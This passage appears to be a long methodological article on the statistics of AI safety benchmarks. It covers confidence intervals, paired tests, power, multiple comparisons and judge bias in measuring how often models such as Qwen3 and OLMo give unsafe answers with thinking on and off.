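The prior has more influence when there is less data. With no failures in 50 prompts, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper limit of 5.7%. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, gives a limit below 4%. Anyone who reports a Bayesian interval for a test this small should also report the prior.

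If there are several answers per prompt, a tester can convert them into an equivalent number of independent answers, p̂(1 − p̂)/SE², where SE is the clustered standard error. This number replaces n in the Wilson formula. In the 400-prompt example, the instruct model's 4,000 answers are equivalent to only about 420 independent ones. But if only two or three prompts ever fail, the clustered standard error is unreliable, and it is safer to calculate the interval from one answer per prompt, even though this wastes some data.

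### Five runs or eight answers per prompt

Latif et al. and In et al. sampled similar numbers of answers per prompt but reported uncertainty differently. In et al. based their main results on one run at temperature 0, then ran the harmfulness tests five times at temperature 1.0 and reported the mean and standard deviation of the five scores. For example, their 1.5-billion-parameter R1-ALT model scored 25.0 ± 1.4 on 250 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak attempts.

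The 1.4 measures how much the score varies from run to run. The average of five runs on those prompts has a smaller standard error, about 0.6 points (1.4 divided by the square root of 5). If the average is used to estimate the rate on new prompts of the same kind, its standard error is about 2.4 points, given a total variance of 0.25 × 0.75 and a run-to-run spread of 1.4 points. Readers who don't know which quantity follows the ± sign could overestimate or underestimate the uncertainty.

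For the same model, the average over all six tests is reported as 12.1 ± 2.3, where 2.3 is the average of the six separate standard deviations. High and low scores partly cancel out in an average, so if the tests vary independently, the six-test average should have a run-to-run standard deviation of only about 1.0 point. The published figure therefore overstates the run-to-run spread, and it also leaves out variation due to the choice of prompts. This makes little difference to the paper's main comparison for that model size, where a rival training method averaged 24.6%.

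One advantage of reporting the spread over runs is that, if the runs are separate, it can reveal a change in the software or hardware that affects many answers at once. The 8-billion-parameter R1-ALT model had a standard deviation of 5.4 points on a test with 64 prompts, where the expected value for independent answers is at most 4.1. With only five runs, the excess could be due to chance, but a much larger one would be a reason to check the setup.

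Latif and colleagues' bootstrap intervals include variation from both the choice of prompts and the sampling of answers, so they are a better basis for a general claim about the model. Latif and colleagues say that training seeds and judge errors are outside the intervals' scope. They published all 6,400 labels from the test of VibeThinker and its retrained versions, so readers can recalculate the intervals or estimate the within-prompt variance. But the files don't include the text of the answers, so readers can't use them to check the judge's labels.

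For most safety tests, the best headline figure is the unsafe rate averaged over several answers per prompt, with an interval that includes the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. The run-to-run standard deviation is also useful if the report labels it as such.

### What a report should state

Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses below each score, with the number of questions and, where it applies, the number of clusters. Safety tests also need to account for missing answers. When Latif and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 1,200 AILuminate prompts, it returned nothing for 115 of them, and the provider blocked another 96. Counting these 211 as safe gave an unsafe rate of 2.5%, compared with 3.0% for the 989 answers the judge read.

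A reader needs the following to interpret an unsafe rate:

- whether it is an average for these prompts, an average for prompts like them, or the chance of at least one unsafe answer in a stated number of tries
- the number of prompts, the number of distinct requests behind them, the number of answers per prompt, and the weight of each prompt set in a combined score
- the method used for the interval, and whether it covers the choice of prompts or only repeated runs
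- the number of missing or blocked answers and how the testers counted them
- the thinking mode, sampling settings, length limit and judge
- the label of every answer, with its prompt and run number, or a place to download them

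## How should a gap of a few points be tested?

When Latif and colleagues turned on thinking in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the unsafe rate rose from 16.4% (95% Wilson interval 14.7% to 18.3%) to 18.9% (17.1% to 20.9%). Although the intervals overlap, a better analysis of the same answers gives a p-value below 0.001 for the difference.

### The difference needs its own interval

Each interval shows how far one rate could be from its true value. If the true rates were equal, at a value where the intervals overlap, the lower measured rate would have to be too low and the higher one too high at the same time, which is less likely than either error alone. If two independent rates have the same standard error, their 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9 standard errors, but the difference is significant at the 5% level from 2.8.

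A direct test uses the standard error of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For the 4B model this is 1.3 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.1 to +5.2 points. The result is borderline because the interval only just includes zero, although the separate intervals overlapped by more than a point.

Both modes answered the same prompts and often complied with the same ones, but this calculation still treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different prompts. A paired comparison averages the difference between the modes on each prompt, so a prompt that is equally hard for both adds nothing to the noise.

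Let a_i be the per-prompt probability of an unsafe answer with thinking, and b_i the same probability without it. With n prompts and K answers per prompt in each mode, the paired standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(a_i-b_i)+\frac{1}{K}\Big(\operatorname{mean}[a_i(1-a_i)]+\operatorname{mean}[b_i(1-b_i)]\Big)}{n}}$$

The first term is small if thinking shifts the risk by about the same amount on every prompt. The second term is the sum of the two modes' within-prompt variances. Pairing can't reduce it, because the random draws for the two modes are independent.

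Suppose a tester takes the two hypothetical models from earlier, each unsafe 9% of the time on 400 prompts, and compares each with an exact copy of itself, using one answer per prompt. An unpaired analysis gives a standard error of 2.02 points for both comparisons. Pairing the answers by prompt lowers it to 0.50 points for the instruct model, which nearly always gives the same result on a prompt. The thinking model fails half the time on 56 of the prompts, so pairing lowers its standard error only to 1.32 points.

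The first term also contributes when the thinking model is compared with the instruct model. If their risky prompts overlap as much as possible, the variance of a_i − b_i is 0.03 and the within-prompt variances add 0.04, so the paired standard error is again 1.32 points. Ten answers per prompt would lower it to 0.92. Doubling the number of prompts, with one answer to each, would lower it to 0.94 with a fifth as many answers.

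### Counting the disagreements

With one answer per prompt, the standard paired test is McNemar's. It ignores every prompt that got the same label in both conditions, because such a prompt can't show which condition is worse. If the two conditions have the same unsafe rate, each remaining prompt is equally likely to favour either one, like a fair coin. For b disagreements in one direction and c in the other, the exact two-sided p-value is

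$$p=2\sum_{j=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{j}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

with a maximum of 1.

Latif and colleagues give a small example from a check of VibeThinker-3B on 200 mathematics problems, where the original model scored 93% and a retrained version scored 88%. Only the original solved 16 of the problems, and only the retrained version solved 6. A fair coin tossed 22 times splits at least that unevenly 5.2% of the time, so a paired test gives p = 0.052. An unpaired test of the two scores gives p = 0.088.

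McNemar's test is the same calculation as the older sign test, which counts wins and losses and drops ties. Wang shows that the sign test, a bootstrap over questions and the paired variance formula give nearly the same answer when there are enough disagreements. In each case, the difference between wins and losses, divided by the square root of their sum, is roughly a standard normal score.

McNemar's test needs exactly one label per prompt in each condition. A tester with several answers per prompt should either average each model's labels for each prompt and use the paired standard error, or resample whole prompts, keeping both models' answers together. Treating eight pairs of answers to one prompt as eight separate disagreements would repeat the clustering mistake described earlier.

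### Thinking on and off in Qwen3

The Qwen3 comparison is a good test of these methods because the two modes share the same weights. Latif and colleagues used greedy decoding to generate one answer per prompt in each mode of the four models. A loading error dropped four of the 1,640 prompts, leaving 1,636. Each model ran at the same numerical precision in both modes, and the two larger models had their weights compressed to four bits.

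The table gives the unsafe rates for final answers, followed by the difference in points. The unpaired intervals are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Off | On | Unpaired 95% interval | Paired difference | Paired 95% interval | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | +2.3 to +9.1 | +6.2 | +3.9 to +8.4 | < 0.001 |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | +5.8 to +12.4 | +9.2 | +7.1 to +11.4 | < 0.001 |
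| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | −0.1 to +5.2 | +3.2 | +1.5 to +4.9 | < 0.001 |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | −1.0 to +4.4 | +1.7 | +0.1 to +3.4 | 0.0535 |

For the two smallest models, any of these methods would have detected the effect. Pairing changes the conclusion for the 4B model, partly because the estimate rises from 2.5 to 3.2 points. The paired analysis uses only prompts that got a final answer in both modes. The 4B model answered 31 prompts only with thinking off, and judging by the counts, about half of those answers were unsafe. Dropping these prompts lowers the unsafe rate with thinking off.

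The gap is hard to judge for the 8B model, which gave 299 unsafe answers out of 1,636 without thinking and 325 out of 1,626 with it. The paired difference and the p-value together imply that 112 prompts got unsafe answers only with thinking and 84 only without. The other 1,430 prompts got the same label both times.

These counts give a paired standard error of 0.86 points, compared with 1.38 for the unpaired analysis. An unpaired test would need about two and a half times as many prompts to be equally precise.

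### What a p-value of 0.0535 means

If thinking made no difference to the 8B model's unsafe rate, a split at least as uneven as 112 to 84 would occur about 5.35% of the time, which is just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. But Latif and colleagues' paired bootstrap interval runs from 0.06 to 3.44, and an interval that excludes zero usually counts as significant.

The normal approximation gives 28/√196 = 2.0, or p = 0.046. The exact test is slightly more conservative because it includes the full probability of the observed split. With one more prompt that was unsafe only with thinking, the split would have been 113 to 84, and the exact p-value would also have been about 0.046.

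A rerun could easily change the result by that much, even with greedy decoding. The OLMo checkpoint that Latif and colleagues tested twice also went from 4.8% to 5.4% on AILuminate, a difference of about seven answers. Chance therefore largely determines whether the Qwen3 result falls above or below 0.05.

The best estimate is that thinking raises the 8B model's rate of unsafe answers by 1.7 points. The interval includes both almost no change and an increase of 3.4 points, which would mean nearly a fifth more unsafe answers. It would therefore be wrong to report either that thinking has no effect on the model's safety or that the increase is established.

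The results also don't show that thinking does less harm in the 8B model than in the 4B one, although the p-value is above 0.05 for the 8B model and below 0.001 for the 4B. The two effects have nearly identical standard errors and differ by 1.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.2 for the difference (treating the two experiments as independent). Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The effects in the 1.7B and 8B models differ by 7.5 points, which is much too large to attribute to chance, but those two models also ran at different numerical precision, so size may not be the only cause.

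### How much noise pairing leaves

Wang measured the noise in more than 100,000 paired comparisons of language models, using tests of whether answers are correct. In most tests, the paired standard error with one answer per question was close to the standard error of a single model's score:

$$\mathrm{SE}(A-B)\approx\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is the model's accuracy. The unpaired standard error is larger by a factor of √2, so pairing typically halves the variance.

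Wang explains the pattern by assuming that the chance of a correct answer varies across questions according to a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which puts the chance near 0 or 1 for most questions and in between for some. If two models have the same chance on each question, all the variance in their difference comes from sampling. That variance is 2u(1 − u) for a question with chance u, and its average over the distribution is exactly p(1 − p).

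The rule works fairly well for the Qwen3 safety comparison, although it comes from tests of correctness. It predicts paired standard errors of 1.25, 1.19, 0.95 and 0.98 points for the four models, in order of model size, compared with the 1.16, 1.10, 0.86 and 0.86 implied by the published intervals. The rule is therefore useful when a paper publishes two unsafe rates on the same prompts but no labels. It doesn't help with rates from different prompt sets, because their results can't be paired.

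Wang also found that at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, the prediction noise in a paired comparison usually exceeds the data noise. The same questions tend to be hard for similar models, so most of the data noise cancels, while the prediction noise stays. Averaging several answers per question therefore helps a paired comparison much more than it helps a single model's score.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of typical models near 50% accuracy, with one answer per problem, needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. On MATH500, the data part of the paired standard error was usually less than half the prediction part.

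Another of Wang's examples compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 software repair tasks. With one answer per task, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors. After averaging over five consecutive checkpoints, they differed by 3.5 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance.

Lowering the temperature doesn't remove the noise from a comparison between models, just as it doesn't for a single model's score. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise was data noise at temperature 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, but the total was about the same.

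Averaging several answers per state may help less when a safety test compares thinking and non-thinking modes. In the banking tasks of Jia and colleagues, thinking changed which states were dangerous for Qwen3-8B. The published variance shares and the correlation of 0.61 between the two modes' p_i values imply a variance of roughly 0.15 for a_i − b_i, compared with 0.10 for the two within-prompt terms combined. Sampling eight answers per state instead of one would lower the paired standard error from about 4.6 points to 3.7, and no number of answers would bring it much below 3.6.

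These estimates come from one model and 117 states, so the balance could differ for ordinary harmful requests. A tester can check by sampling a few answers per prompt in each mode and computing both terms before allocating the remaining runs.

With enough averaging, a very small difference can become statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models, one with a 60% chance of success on every question and the other with a 61% chance. Enough samples will show that the second is better, but someone still has to decide whether one point matters.

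### How many prompts a small gap needs

The power of a test is the probability that it finds a true difference of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂ and the two sets of answers are independent, the number of prompts needed per model at the 5% level is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 is the usual significance threshold, measured in standard errors. The 0.84 is the extra margin that puts the estimate beyond that threshold in 80% of repetitions. Separating a 10% unsafe rate from a 12% one takes 7.85 × 0.1956/0.0004, or about 3,800 prompts. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, separating 10% from 11% takes almost four times as many.

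The 4.6-point limit for 320 prompts in the first section comes from the significance threshold alone. When unsafe rates are near 10%, each model's rate has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/320), or 1.68 points. The difference between the two rates has a standard error of 2.37 points, which is multiplied by 1.96 to give the 4.6-point threshold. If the true gap were 4.6 points, a test would detect it only about half the time, since the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. For 80% power with one model at 10%, the other's rate would have to be about 17.6%, a gap of 7.6 points.

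The next table gives the same figures, in percentage points, for several sizes of safety test. The first model is unsafe 10% of the time and the second is worse. The last column uses Wang's rule for paired comparisons with one answer per prompt.

| Prompts | Where the number comes from | Smallest significant gap, unpaired | 80% power, unpaired | 80% power, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Requests behind four of In and colleagues' tests | 8.3 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
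| 320 | The example above | 4.6 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| 440 | SORRY-Bench | 4.0 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| 876 | Larsen's requests from AdvBench and HarmBench | 2.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 1,200 | AILuminate public set | 2.4 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 1,636 | The Qwen3 comparison | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

None of these tests can reliably detect a two-point gap, even with pairing. By Wang's rule, a paired test would need about 1,900 prompts to do so, half as many as an unpaired test. With the common test sets of 100 to 500 prompts, a paired test can detect gaps of roughly 4 to 10 points.

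The Qwen3 comparison had unsafe rates near 19% for its 8B model, so it was less sensitive than the last row suggests. With a standard error of 0.86 points, it had 80% power only for gaps of at least 2.4 points. If thinking really adds 1.7 points, we should expect a borderline p-value from a test of this size, and a repeat with the same design and size would have only about an even chance of reaching significance.

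Averaging over repeated runs can make up for a short list of prompts only if enough of the noise comes from sampling. Before the experiment, testers should therefore calculate the smallest gap they could detect, using the paired formula with variances from a pilot run. Calculating power afterwards from the observed gap adds no information, because the result only restates the p-value.

### Wrong signs and exaggerated gaps

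A test with low power can give a wrong answer, which can be worse than missing an effect. Jia and colleagues simulated 5,000 single-run comparisons for Qwen3-8B in the travel tasks. The 4.6-point drop from thinking had the wrong sign in 14% of them and came out at less than half its true size in 25%.

The 14% follows from the run-to-run standard deviations estimated earlier, about 1.5 points without thinking and 3.9 with it. With one run in each mode, the difference has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so the true effect is only 1.1 standard deviations from zero. Four runs per mode would halve the standard deviation, and the sign would be wrong in fewer than 2% of comparisons.

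A smaller effect can be more reliable. In the office tasks, thinking lowered the rate by only 2.6 points, but the sign was wrong in just 2% of the simulations. There were nearly twice as many states, and most were safe in every run, so the spread of the difference was about 1.3 points. For SmolLM3-3B, where the average effect was 0.7 points, the sign was wrong in 43% of the simulations, close to the 50% expected by chance.

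These simulations reuse the same states, so they leave out the noise from the choice of tasks. The 4.6-point effect is also an estimate, based on eight runs without thinking and four with it, and has a standard error of about 2 points from sampling alone. Someone who wrote a new set of travel tasks could get the wrong sign more often than 14% of the time.

Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. In the travel tasks, a single-run difference must be at least 8.2 points to be significant, even for a claim about only those exact states. If the differences are roughly normal, about one comparison in five would reach that threshold in the right direction. Those differences would average about 10 points, more than twice the true effect. If researchers published only those comparisons, readers would see consistent but badly inflated effects, and a larger follow-up study would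 seem to fail to replicate them.

If a published gap is only just significant and comes from a small test, the true gap is probably smaller than reported. This applies less when the researchers would have published the result whether or not it was significant, as Latif and colleagues did with their 8B model.

### Several tests at once

Safety papers usually compare several models on several prompt sets. If six independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. With twenty tests, it is 64%.

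Latif and colleagues had six paired comparisons of final answers, one for each of the four Qwen3 sizes and one for the final OLMo Think and Instruct models on each of two prompt sets. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0083. Four comparisons meet this threshold. The 8B Qwen3 comparison does not, and neither does the OLMo comparison on SORRY-Bench (p = 0.0090).

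Holm's method gives the same overall protection against false alarms as Bonferroni's and is less strict, so there is rarely a good reason to prefer Bonferroni's for a list of p-values like this one. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. The four smallest p-values are well below their thresholds. The OLMo p-value is also below its threshold of 0.05/2, or 0.025. The p-value for the 8B comparison is slightly too large even for the ordinary threshold of 0.05.

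No correction for multiple comparisons can account for comparisons that a paper leaves out. Latif and colleagues call their tests exploratory and note that correcting for six tests doesn't cover every analysis they ran during development. A team that tries several judges, prompt sets and temperatures before choosing which to report has run more tests than its tables show. Writing down the main comparison in advance avoids most of this problem.

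A correction is also unnecessary for someone who uses only the 8B model and planned from the start to look only at that result, because they have only one test. The correction matters for claims such as "thinking made at least one of these models less safe", or when a paper highlights whichever gap turned out largest.

If several prompt sets measure similar behaviour in the same two models, combining them can be more useful than testing each separately. Wang recommends dividing each difference by its paired standard error, adding the results, and dividing by the square root of the number of tests. For OLMo, the two prompt sets give differences of 2.9 and 5.7 standard errors, which combine to about 6. Two sets with differences of 1.5 standard errors each, neither significant alone, would combine to 2.1, which is significant. Averaging the raw scores can do worse than using the larger set alone,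 because the small set adds so much noise.

### Testing a claim of no difference

A developer can't use a non-significant difference to show that turning on thinking leaves a model as safe as before, because the difference between any two models will be non-significant if the test is small enough. With 50 prompts, even unsafe rates of 10% and 20% would usually not differ significantly.

An equivalence test starts by assuming that the difference is large enough to matter, and the data have to show otherwise. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test then has to rule out both an increase and a decrease larger than that margin, each at the 5% level. To do this, the tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference, which excludes 5% at each end, and checks that all of it lies within the margin.

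For the 8B Qwen3 model, the 90% interval runs from about +0.3 to +3.1 points, so a developer who had chosen a margin of 2 or even 3 points could not use the equivalence test to claim that the two modes are equally safe within that margin. The exact test doesn't establish that the modes differ, either.

For a safety decision, usually only an increase in the unsafe rate matters. The developer can then run a non-inferiority test, which is half of the equivalence test and checks only the upper end of the interval. With a margin of 3 points, the 8B model would fail this test too.

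The margin should depend on the unsafe rate and the severity of the harm. A margin of two points may be tolerable if the unsafe rate is 20% on requests for mild insults. At a rate of 1% on requests for weapons, the same margin would allow the rate to triple. Evaluators should choose the margin before they see the interval, since some margin will always be wide enough.

Showing that two modes are equivalent within a given margin takes about as many prompts as finding a difference the size of that margin. Suppose both modes are unsafe 10% of the time and the margin is 2 points. For an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test, the tester needs about 3,900 prompts per mode in an unpaired comparison, or 1,900 in a paired one under Wang's rule.

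The retrained VibeThinker from the mathematics example comes closer to passing. In the eight-answer test, its unsafe rate was 0.2 points below the original's, with a 90% interval of about −1.7 to +1.3. The two models' averages would therefore count as equivalent within 2 points if that margin had been set in advance. But the retrained model's rate was 0.9 points higher on SORRY-Bench and 1.3 points lower on AILuminate, and Latif and colleagues warn against taking the near-zero average difference to mean that the model's behaviour hadn't changed. The same caution applies to thinking modes. In the 8B Qwen3 model, the two modes differed by only 28 unsafe answers overall but got different labels on 196 prompts.

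## What besides chance can produce a gap of a few points?

An error bar covers only what varies between the imagined repetitions of a test. The models' training, the decoding settings, the length limit and the judge stay the same in every repetition. If one of them affects thinking and instruct answers differently, it shifts the gap by the same amount every time, and the error bar doesn't reflect that shift.

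More data can make a biased result look more convincing. Suppose a hidden bias of 2 points had affected the comparison of the two modes in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, where the paired standard error was 0.86 points. The nominal 95% interval would then contain the true gap only 36% of the time. Doubling the number of prompts would narrow the interval without removing the bias, so the interval would contain the true gap only 9% of the time.

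### Separately trained models

Latif and colleagues found that the final 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think model gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of the SORRY-Bench prompts, compared with 3.9% for Instruct. On AILuminate the rates were 15.3% and 9.8%. The paired differences are 3.7 points (95% interval 1.2 to 6.2) and 5.6 points (3.7 to 7.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the two models also had different training data and objectives, and the unsafe rates at each stage of training suggest that these differences matter a lot.

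| After this stage | SORRY-Bench, Instruct | SORRY-Bench, Think | AILuminate, Instruct | AILuminate, Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example answers | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| Better and worse answers | 5.3% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 18.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

Think was less safe than Instruct after every stage. But Instruct's rate on AILuminate rose by 5.0 points between the first stage and the last, nearly as much as the final gap between the two models.

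Other OLMo models show even larger effects of training. Ettinger and colleagues also trained five models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, using different data for each. Latif and colleagues tested these on SORRY-Bench and found unsafe rates ranging from 10.3% for the model trained on instruction following to 55.7% for the one labelled General.

The length of training also affects safety scores. Ettinger and colleagues first released the 32-billion-parameter Think model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then trained it to 2,300 steps on the same data, which covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Its score on their own safety tests, where higher is safer, rose from 68.8 to 83.6, even though both versions think before answering.

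A change of training recipe alone could therefore easily produce a gap of 4 to 6 points between Think and Instruct. To isolate the effect of reasoning, a team would have to train two models from the same base on the same prompts and final answers, include reasoning traces for only one, and repeat this with several training seeds.

Separately trained models may also differ in how much of the test was in their training data. The SORRY-Bench and AILuminate prompts were public before OLMo 3 and Qwen3 were released, and Latif and colleagues did not check for overlap with the training data. A model trained on the prompts may refuse them more often than it refuses similar requests. Comparing a single model with thinking on and off avoids this problem.

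### Settings that suit only one mode

Identical decoding settings can still favour one mode. Reasoning models sometimes get stuck repeating nearly the same reasoning, and *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that low temperatures increase this risk. Providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1.

For at least one instruct model, temperature makes little difference within the normal range. Latif and colleagues tested OLMo Instruct after its imitation stage at several temperatures. Between 0 and 1, its unsafe rate stayed between 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench and between 5.2% and 6.0% on AILuminate, which is about as much as it varies between two runs at the same temperature. At 1.3, the rates rose to 8.3% and 14.1%. At 1.6 they fell again, but only because the text had become incoherent. SORRY-Bench's own judge scored none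 of the responses at that temperature as fulfilling the request.

Testers can either give both modes the same settings or use the settings recommended for each. Ettinger and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 32,768 tokens for both thinking and instruct models in their main set of chat evaluations. Identical settings remove one possible cause of a gap, but a comparison at temperature 0 may run the thinking mode at a setting its developer advises against. Recommended settings are closer to what users get, but a gap could then come from the sampling instead of the reasoning.

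A third condition, the instruct mode run with the settings recommended for thinking, can separate the effect of the settings from the effect of thinking. Jia and colleagues ran this control for their banking tasks and found that the settings had almost no effect. There is little reason to leave it out, since it needs only one extra set of short answers.

Length limits often differ as well. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of models that keep reasoning after being told not to, used temperature 0 throughout but gave its locally run Qwen3 models 4,096 tokens with thinking on and 1,024 in most of the conditions with thinking off. A model that reasons anyway could use up the smaller allowance before it answers. Latif and colleagues allowed their local reasoning models 12,000 tokens and OLMo Instruct 1,024. If an Instruct answer became harmful only after the cutoff, the judge never received that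 part, which would make Instruct look slightly safer than it is. Nobody has measured how often this happened. Giving both modes a limit that almost no answer reaches would fix the problem, and studies should report how many answers reached it.

### Answers that never arrive

In late 2024, government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same mathematics test on the same model with the same kind of prompt, and all three got different scores. According to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the institutes traced the discrepancy to differences in token limits and in how their software extracted the final answer from the text.

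Missing answers can greatly change a model's measured unsafe rate. VibeThinker-3B never finished its reasoning on more than a third of the AILuminate prompts. Its unsafe rate is 18.3% if the missing answers are excluded, 11.7% if they all count as safe, and 47.9% if they all count as unsafe. The data alone can't show where in this range the rate would be if the model always answered.

Greedy decoding, rather than a short token limit, caused the unfinished traces. These had a median length of about 58,000 characters, compared with 4,300 for complete responses, and 87% of them repeated some passage of 120 characters at least three times, which none of the complete responses did. When Latif and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 on a smaller set of harmful prompts, the model gave a final answer 97.1% of the time, even with a lower limit of 8,192 tokens.

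The right denominator depends on what is being measured. 11.7% is the correct figure for how often a user of this model at temperature 0 receives a harmful final answer, because a missing answer gives the user nothing. But a missing answer is a malfunction, so counting it as a refusal overstates how often the model refuses.

Even a few missing answers matter when the gap is small. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave no final answer to 31 of 1,636 prompts with thinking on and to one with thinking off. Depending on how many of the missing answers would have been unsafe, thinking raised its unsafe rate by 2.1 to 4.1 points. The 8-billion-parameter model gave no final answer to ten prompts, all with thinking on, so the increase is between 1.6 and 2.2 points. Each percentage point of missing answers in either mode widens the range by one point.

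The missing answers may not resemble the others, since the 4-billion-parameter model's direct answers to those 31 prompts were unsafe about three times as often as usual. A tester can generate the missing answers again with a higher limit or temperature. If some are still missing, the tester can report the gap twice, counting them all as safe and then all as unsafe.

### Harmful text in the reasoning trace

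The gaps that Latif and colleagues measured in Qwen3 grow when unsafe reasoning traces count as failures. The paired increases in failure rate with thinking on are then 10.0, 13.4, 6.5 and 5.2 points, from the smallest model to the largest.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, counting harmful help in the trace turns a borderline result into a clear one, with a gap of 5.2 points and a 95% interval of 3.4 to 7.0. The extra 3.5 points come from about 60 prompts where the trace contained harmful help but the final answer was safe or missing.

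If users can read the trace, the larger gap found by scoring it reflects a real risk, but it doesn't show that thinking makes the final answers worse. Ettinger and colleagues removed the traces before scoring their chat evaluations, which suits a product that hides them. Reporting scores both with and without the traces makes a test useful for products that show them and products that don't.

The trace can also change how a judge labels the answer that follows it. In the eight-answer test of the original VibeThinker, Latif and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 judge each final answer alone and each complete response, which includes both the trace and the answer. For 41 of the 1,600 responses (2.6%), the judge labelled the final answer unsafe but the complete response safe. That share is as large as many of the gaps that people want to interpret.

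Cutting long texts before judging them can also produce a gap. Latif and colleagues kept only the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters of any text longer than 6,000 characters. A judge can't flag harmful instructions in the part that was removed. Traces are much more likely than direct answers to be that long, so this error mostly affects the thinking mode.

### When the judge is wrong more often in one mode

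Two numbers summarize a judge's errors. The sensitivity s is the share of truly unsafe answers that the judge labels unsafe, and the false-positive rate f is the share of truly safe answers that it labels unsafe. If the true unsafe rate is p, the observed rate r is

$$r = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

If the judge's sensitivity s and false-positive rate f are the same in both modes, the judge can't create a gap where there is none. It only shrinks a real gap, multiplying it by s − f. With s = 90% and f = 5%, a true gap of 2 points would appear as 1.7.

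Now suppose that both modes are truly unsafe 10% of the time and the judge's sensitivity is 90% for both, but its false-positive rate is 2% for instruct answers and 5% for thinking answers. The observed rates are

$$0.9\times0.1+0.02\times0.9=10.8\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9\times0.1+0.05\times0.9=13.5\%$$

Thinking appears to raise the unsafe rate by 2.7 points, although it has no effect on that rate. Sampling more answers per prompt would only make the estimate of this false gap more precise. A paired comparison on 1,636 prompts would find the gap statistically significant about nine times in ten, according to Wang's rule for paired standard errors.

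False positives matter most when few answers are unsafe. If 1% of answers are unsafe and 2% of safe answers are wrongly labelled unsafe, the observed rate is 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the answers labelled unsafe are actually safe. A gap between two very safe models may therefore mostly reflect how often each model's safe answers are mislabelled.

Judges' false-positive rates may plausibly differ between modes. Latif and colleagues examined 246 cases where three judges disagreed, and in 134 of them only Claude Haiku had labelled the answer unsafe. These were often borderline explanations, long discussions of a harmful topic, or ambiguous short answers. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* describes a similar weakness in keyword classifiers, which flagged wordy refusals as partial compliance. According to the paper, using such a classifier would have created or reversed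 five of the study's findings. If thinking makes a model explain its refusals at greater length, judges with this weakness will make more mistakes on its answers. Latif and colleagues had no human labels, so their data can't show whether this happened.

### How much the judges disagree

On one shared set of responses, Latif and colleagues found that Claude Haiku labelled about 23% unsafe, a GPT model 16% and Claude Opus 11%. Haiku and Opus agreed on 87% of the responses. Since their rates differ by 12 points, nearly all of their disagreements must be cases that Haiku considered unsafe and Opus considered safe. (The Opus judge declined to score some answers on the most sensitive topics, and the comparison leaves those out.)

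Each judge was much more consistent with itself, giving the same label on 95% to 99% of repeated readings, so taking the majority label from several readings by one judge does little to reduce this kind of error. The choice of judge also affects how unstable a model appears. Larsen found that 32% of prompts flipped for Llama 3.1 8B when a larger Llama model was the judge, but 27.3% flipped when Claude 3.5 Haiku was.

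Latif and colleagues report that the judges nevertheless ranked the checkpoints in almost the same order. That is reassuring for large differences, but less so for models with similar scores. Among three OLMo models they give as examples, each judge rates a different one the least safe.

They also used two other judges to compare Qwen3 with thinking on and off. One was Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, and the other was SORRY-Bench's own judge, which measures how often a model fulfils harmful requests. The table gives the increase with thinking on, in points.

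| Model | Claude Haiku, both prompt sets | Llama Guard 2, AILuminate | SORRY-Bench's judge, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | +5.7 | +13.2 | +14.0 |
| 1.7B | +9.1 | +12.5 | +22.2 |
| 4B | +2.5 | +5.8 | +21.9 |
| 8B | +1.7 | +5.5 | +21.5 |

All twelve differences have the same sign, so a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain their direction. But for the 8-billion-parameter model, the size of the difference ranges from 1.7 to 21.5 points, much more than you would expect from any of the error bars.

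The columns differ in their judges, their prompts, and possibly the text that the judges read. In a related experiment with reworded requests, SORRY-Bench's judge read most of the English responses with their traces attached. If it did the same here, some of the increase in the last column comes from harmful text in the traces. Latif and colleagues warn that absolute rates from different judges are not interchangeable.

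### Correcting the rate with human labels

If the judge's error rates are known, solving the earlier equation for p gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

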